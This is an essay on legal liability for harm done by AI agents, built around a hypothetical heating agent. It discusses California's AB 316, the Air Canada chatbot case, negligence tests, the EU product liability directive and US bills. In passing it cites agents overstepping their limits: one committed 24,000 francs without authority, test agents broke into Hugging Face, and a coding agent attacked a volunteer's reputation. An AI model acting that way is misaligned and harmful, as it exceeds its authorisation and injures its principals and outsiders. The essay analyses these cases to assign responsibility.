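Landlords can also still use part of the old argument by claiming that the harm was unforeseeable. A landlord cannot argue that the agent did it by itself, but may still argue that nobody could have expected the agent to ignore the tenant's message. The legislature was right to treat these arguments differently. The first would excuse the landlord because the software acted independently, whatever the landlord knew, whereas the second depends on what the landlord could have known, which a court can check against evidence. But if courts require that the exact sequence of events was foreseeable, the second argument will succeed nearly as often as the first would have.

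Comparative fault matters because a defendant in California pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to their own share of the fault. If a jury assigned 40% of the fault to the heating agent, nobody would pay that share of those damages. AB 316 should prevent this, since software is presumably neither a person nor an entity. However, a jury that cannot blame the software may shift some of its share to the victim, as some mock jurors did. For example, it might fault the tenant for not calling anyone when the radiators went cold.

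### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known attempt at a similar defence failed in Canada nearly two years before AB 316 took effect. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, was booking a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot wrote that customers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to that policy.

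In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He also didn't think Moffatt should have had to check the page the chatbot linked to, since customers have no reason to trust one part of a website less than another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

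The decision does not bind any court, and the facts were simple. Air Canada could have found the mistake by comparing the chatbot's answers with its own policy page, whereas the heating agent's mistake appears only on a cold night when somebody is ill. But Rivers rejected the defence without a special statute, which suggests that AB 316 mostly spares plaintiffs from having to argue a point they would probably have won. That still helps in front of a jury, because people readily blame an AI that seems to have made its own decision.

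Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, compared AI agents with tools in September 2026. The common law already treats programs in much the same way. The comparison is a good answer to a company that blames its software as if it were a separate culprit. It is less helpful for deciding how much care the company should have taken, because somebody who picks up a hammer knows what it will do. The landlord did not know what the agent would do, and had bought it partly to avoid thinking about the heating.

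Some of the experts who spoke to Johnson suggested that the FTC could treat unauthorised hacking by agents as an unfair or deceptive trade practice and fine the developers.

### What the tenant would still have to prove

Suppose the block of flats is in Truckee, a town in the Californian mountains where January nights often fall well below freezing. The tenant sues the landlord and the firm for negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in its analysis of AB 316, starts from the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill". To use that rule, the tenant has to establish the four parts of a negligence claim:

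- Duty. The landlord plainly owes care to the people in the building. The firm has never dealt with her, but a company that sells software to control the heating in people's homes should expect to owe them some care too.
- Breach. She has to identify something that a careful landlord or a careful firm would have done differently, such as making an exception for frost or testing how the agent responds to reports of illness.
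- Causation. She has to show that she would probably have escaped hypothermia if the boiler had stayed on. The defendants may reply that pneumonia would have put her in hospital anyway, in which case they would owe her only for the extra harm.
- Foreseeable harm. Her injury has to be of a kind that makes the omission careless. Hypothermia is an obvious danger of cutting off someone's heat on a freezing night.

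Software makes the second and fourth of these harder. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that a developer cannot predict which particular error a model will make, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take to carry out a vague request. Anat Lior has argued that courts can avoid this difficulty by asking only whether failures of this general kind were foreseeable. Yao accepts that this establishes a duty to take some care, but thinks it does not settle how to divide the fault among several parties. Yao is right, because both the firm and the landlord could have foreseen some sort of trouble, and a jury would still need to know which of them should have prevented it.

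Yao's solution is to find the point in the agent's log where it left the task the human had authorised. This works well for one of Yao's examples. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and in the end he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to contact people but not to spend that kind of money, so it would be clear from the log that the agent left its task when it agreed to the sponsorship.

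The heating agent's log would show nothing of the kind, because the agent followed the timetable exactly. A jury that looked only for a departure from instructions would find no fault in the agent's design and blame the landlord alone. That may be too generous to the firm. If the firm advertised an agent that could deal with tenants, it should have checked whether the agent took any account of what they wrote.

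### Learned Hand's formula

Courts need some way to decide whether a missing precaution was careless. The American judge Learned Hand suggested one in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge full of flour had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sunk. The barge's attendant, who could have raised the alarm, had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand thought that whether his absence was careless depended on three quantities: the burden of taking the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P), and the size of the loss if an accident happens (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

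B < P × L.

The numbers in this heating agent example are invented. Before release, the firm could spend $20,000 to check how the agent handles messages about illness on cold nights and fix any problems it finds. The agent will run the heating in 50,000 homes. Without the check, each home faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury that costs $100,000. The firm should therefore expect five injuries and a loss of $500,000. Skipping the check would be negligent because the expected loss is 25 times what the check costs.

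Whether the check is worthwhile depends much more on the probability of injury, which the firm has to estimate before anyone has been hurt, than on how well the check works. Even if it prevented only one of the five injuries, it would save $100,000. The check stops being worthwhile if the chance of injury is below 1 in 250,000 per home. A firm that honestly and reasonably put the chance at one in ten million would expect a loss of only $500, and would not be negligent for skipping the check, even if the estimate later proved wrong. But a firm that never tried to estimate the risk cannot defend itself with a number made up afterwards.

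Under the formula, the firm would be careless to skip the $20,000 test, but the landlord would not, because with twelve flats the landlord's expected loss is only $120. The landlord would still be careless to leave out the instruction "leave the heat on if it is freezing or if anyone says they are ill". Adding it takes only a few minutes, and the gas for a few extra nights costs little when spread over a whole building.

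Hand's formula has well-known weaknesses. It makes no distinction between a broken hip and a broken boiler once both have been priced, and it doesn't account for who bears the loss. A firm that saved money by knowingly exposing sick people to the cold would seem callous even if its calculations were correct. Courts mostly use the formula as a rough guide, which is enough for the heating agent because the cost of precaution and the expected harm are so far apart.

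### Judging an agent that has no intentions

Many legal rules, including American hacking law, depend on what somebody intended, and nobody has shown that a language model intends anything. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards instead. The law has long done this with people, comparing their conduct with that of a reasonable person, whatever they were thinking. Courts could treat an AI agent as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions. Or they could drop intention and require the people who make and use the agent to reduce its risks to a reasonable level. Under either approach, humans and companies would be liable.

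Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one. This would help the tenant considerably, because existing law holds the landlord liable for a human caretaker's negligence but not for a program's lapse. Under their proposed principle, a court would compare the agent's conduct with a reasonable caretaker's and hold the landlord liable if it fell short.

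Human conduct is not always the right comparison, however. The standard for a human driver would probably have excused the Cruise car's first impact with the pedestrian, although the car could have reacted fast enough to avoid her. In other cases the human standard may be too strict, because a machine that is safer than people overall will still make a few mistakes that no person would make. It seems about right for the heating agent, since a person and the agent can both easily read a message and leave a boiler on.

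Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, want to keep more of the older vocabulary. They would use an agent's observable features as evidence about the humans behind it. How strongly it pursues goals would be a proxy for intent, how it predicts outcomes for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. They compare this with earlier legal devices, including the Roman rule that masters could be liable for the business dealings of their slaves, who were not legal persons. A master was liable in full for a deal he had ordered, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund the slave managed.

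The safety features are the most convincing of the three proxies, because people chose them and a court can ask why. The proxy for intent is riskier, because a court might wrongly infer from the persistence of OpenAI's test agents that somebody at the company wanted the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What a reasonable developer does

Someone still has to decide what reasonable care means for a developer, which is difficult when the industry's products and precautions change every few months. A surgeon accused of negligence can call other surgeons to describe normal practice, but two AI developers may have very different practices and may both have adopted them recently.

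Industry practice would not settle the matter in any case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's judgments, two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. By the same reasoning, a heating firm could not excuse itself by proving that none of its competitors tested for messages about illness.

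Yao tries to describe what a "Reasonable Agent" would need. Its developer would have to make it check its actions against its limits, disclose its uncertainty, confirm important steps with a human, and keep a log that investigators can use. The list is sensible, although an agent that confirmed everything would be useless. The developer also has to decide what the agent does while it waits for an answer, which the list leaves out. In the heating case, the landlord was asleep and would not have answered a text sent at 21:40. The obvious choice was to leave the heat on, which would have cost one night's gas.

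What is reasonable also depends on the developer's position. The heating firm can test how its agent handles cases involving sick tenants and frozen pipes. If the firm built its agent on another company's language model, the model's developer cannot test every situation a heating agent might face, but it can test whether the model tends to reply kindly to people and then ignore what they wrote.

### When a product is not as safe as people may expect

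Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 product liability law. Claimants under the directive do not have to define what a reasonable developer would have done. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and products placed on the market before that date stay under the old rules. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

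Under Europe's product liability directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove fault. The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a local device or a remote server, and treats its developer as the manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

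Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what the particular victim hoped for or the manufacturer planned. Adding a warning to a dangerous product does not make it safe. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, what other products it will connect to, and the needs of the people it is for.

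The court must also consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Andreas Matthias takes nearly the opposite view of machines that change their own settings, but the two positions are compatible if he was writing about blame. It may be fair to make a company pay even if no one there did anything wrong, because the company can choose to sell a machine that learns, charge for it, and insure against the results.

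For the same reason, a developer cannot defeat a claim by showing that its product worked as configured. The test is how safe the product is, and a product can conform to a dangerous specification. Cruise's car followed its rules when it set off again with a woman underneath it, and few people would call that car as safe as the public is entitled to expect. A developer also cannot escape liability by pointing to a customer's instruction if customers could be expected to give it. Landlords will write crude timetables, so a firm that sells them an agent has to make it reasonably safe to use with such timetables.

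### Presumptions and defences

Proving a defect in software is expensive, and the evidence is usually on the developer's computers. The directive therefore allows a claimant with a plausible case to ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose that evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of harm, or
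- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes a defect, a causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works to establish that difficulty. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

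A claimant loses one of these shortcuts when the agent works as configured. If the heating agent had shut off the boiler at noon for no reason, the tenant could point to an obvious malfunction. But it shut off the boiler at 22:00 as instructed, so the firm can deny that anything malfunctioned, and the tenant would probably have to rely on the agent's complexity and the firm's own test records.

The developer has several defences. It can prove that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but this defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates that it still controls, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. It can prove that the defect results from obeying the law, but a customer's instructions do not count as law. It can also prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, though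 member states may exclude this defence. The standard is objective, so a developer cannot use this defence merely because it did not look for the defect.

Component suppliers have the closest thing to a defence of following orders. If the heating firm built its agent on another company's model, the model's supplier is not liable for a defect caused by the heating firm's design or its instructions to the supplier. If the model itself was defective, each company is liable for the whole damage, and they can argue afterwards about how to share it.

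### The tenant in Innsbruck

Suppose now that the building is in Innsbruck, Austria, and that the firm puts its agent on sale in January 2027. A few weeks later the tenant goes to hospital. She can claim compensation from the firm even though she never bought anything from it.

A court could well find that the agent was less safe than the public may expect. The firm presented it as something that reads and answers tenants' messages. A tenant who writes that she is in bed with pneumonia, and gets a kind reply, may reasonably expect her message to affect the heating or at least reach a human. The agent was able to change the heating and to alert a human. The firm's best argument would be that timers have turned off people's heating for decades and nobody calls them defective. That might succeed if the agent did nothing but follow a timetable. The defence that nobody could have discovered the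 problem would fail, because the firm could have rerun the night with different messages.

The landlord's carelessness would not reduce what the firm owes the tenant, because under the directive a third party's acts do not reduce the victim's compensation. The landlord is not liable under the directive, which is aimed at manufacturers and suppliers. Only someone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service counts as a new manufacturer, and typing in a timetable is the use the firm expected. To claim from the landlord, the tenant would have to rely on Austrian tenancy law or prove negligence.

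In Truckee, AB 316 stops both defendants from blaming the agent, but she must still show that each was careless. In Innsbruck, she has a strong claim against the firm without having to prove carelessness, but the directive doesn't help her against the landlord, who is more obviously to blame.

### Harms that Europe's directive leaves out

The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage: death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health; damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. Victims can also recover losses that follow from such damage, such as wages lost while in hospital. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the directive.

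Damage to reputation is not on the list either. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom a coding agent accused of hypocrisy and prejudice, would have no claim under the directive unless the attack had caused an illness that a doctor could diagnose. Even then, OpenClaw's developers might be exempt if they supply their free software outside a commercial activity. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and Moffatt could not because his lost refund was a purely financial loss.

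These limits make some sense. Product liability law developed to deal with things like exploding bottles and faulty brakes, where people broadly agree on what counts as safe. They agree much less about which criticism of a named person is unfair, and a developer that had to pay damages for every hurtful sentence might train its models to say nothing critical about anyone. National laws on defamation and data protection still apply. But much of the harm that AI agents did to outsiders in 2026 was to reputations and computer systems, and in those cases the victims will usually have to find a human who was at fault. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but abandoned it in 2025.

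AB 316 has no such list and applies to any alleged harm to the plaintiff. If Shambaugh sued the agent's operator for defamation in California, the operator could not argue that the agent had written the post by itself, but Shambaugh would first have to find out who the operator was.

### For and against liability without fault

The heating agent example also illustrates what strict liability would change. Suppose the $20,000 check would prevent four of the five injuries. If only careless firms have to pay, the firm spends $20,000 on the check and owes nothing for the fifth injury, because it took reasonable care. Somebody else bears the $100,000 loss. Under strict liability, the firm still runs the check, because five injuries would cost it more than the check and one injury, but it also pays for the fifth. It can recover that $100,000 by charging each of the 50,000 homes two dollars more.

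The firm takes the same precaution under both rules, but under strict liability thousands of customers share a loss that would otherwise fall on one sick person. Strict liability also gives the firm a reason to withdraw an agent whose injuries outweigh its benefits, and to look for precautions that no court yet requires. The tenant does not have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, which is a large advantage while nobody is sure what that is.

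The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, argues for strict liability on different grounds. It compares developing the most powerful models to activities such as blasting, which remain very dangerous even when people take reasonable care. In a summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) adds that victims cannot see inside a laboratory to prove negligence, and that large developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. The comparison with blasting may suit a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it doesn't suit a heating agent. The argument about evidence applies to both, although the European disclosure rules would partly address the problem. The European directive also forbids manufacturers from using contracts to exclude their liability to an injured person.

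One argument against strict liability is that a developer may not be able to put a price on its risks. The heating firm can add two dollars to a bill because its product does one thing. A company whose model writes code, advises patients and books flights has no such figure, and its insurer may not either. Some useful products might never reach the market, including some that would prevent more injuries than they cause. Ryan Calo makes a similar point, according to Axios. He doubts that courts will impose strict liability by themselves, because they may regard AI as socially useful. Strict liability also does not settle who should pay. If a business builds an agent on a free model and runs it in somebody else's data centre, the candidates include the business, the model's developer and the data centre's operator.

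Strict liability does not identify who deserves blame, because a firm that ran every test and a firm that ran none would both pay for the injuries they caused. That is acceptable if a court also awards extra damages against the second firm, as the jury did against Tesla. The case for strict liability seems strongest for physical injuries, which are fairly easy to count and insure. It is much weaker for lost business or hurt feelings, where one bad answer could produce claims from thousands of people.

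### The bills in Congress

The Trump administration says it wants AI companies to be liable but does not want new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. Bessent was defending existing law, which mostly requires fault, though his words sound like strict liability. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it remains unsettled under existing law whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

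Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced an AI Agent Accountability Act at the start of October. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest outline of the bill, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Operators would be liable only in narrower circumstances, which involve knowing that the agent would recklessly cause damage.

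Despite the tough language around it, the bill imposes liability for fault. Hawley described it as aimed at "reckless" design and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But "should have known" is a negligence standard, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Ordinary carelessness is a fair reason to make a company pay for damage but a doubtful reason to imprison anyone, and the Model Penal Code would require a gross departure from reasonable care. The bill would not help the tenant, because nobody hacked her boiler.

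Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October (Targeted News Service press release). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the two proposals, only this one would impose strict liability.

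The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, an earlier proposal, is closer to the European approach. It would apply product liability to AI systems, with claims for defective design and failure to warn. Companies that deploy a system would be liable if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it. The landlord did neither, so the firm would again be the main target.

Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) describes the Hawley–Murphy bill as already introduced, whereas Roll Call had reported only a plan to introduce it. Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing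 legislation on company liability.

A federal law could also weaken California's. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). AB 316 might survive, depending on the final wording, because lawyers could argue that it is a general rule about lawsuits rather than a regulation of AI.

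Singapore has so far relied on guidance. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can do, to test them, and to keep humans accountable for them. It does not give victims a new right to compensation, but a court in a negligence case could reasonably consult it when deciding what a reasonable operator does.
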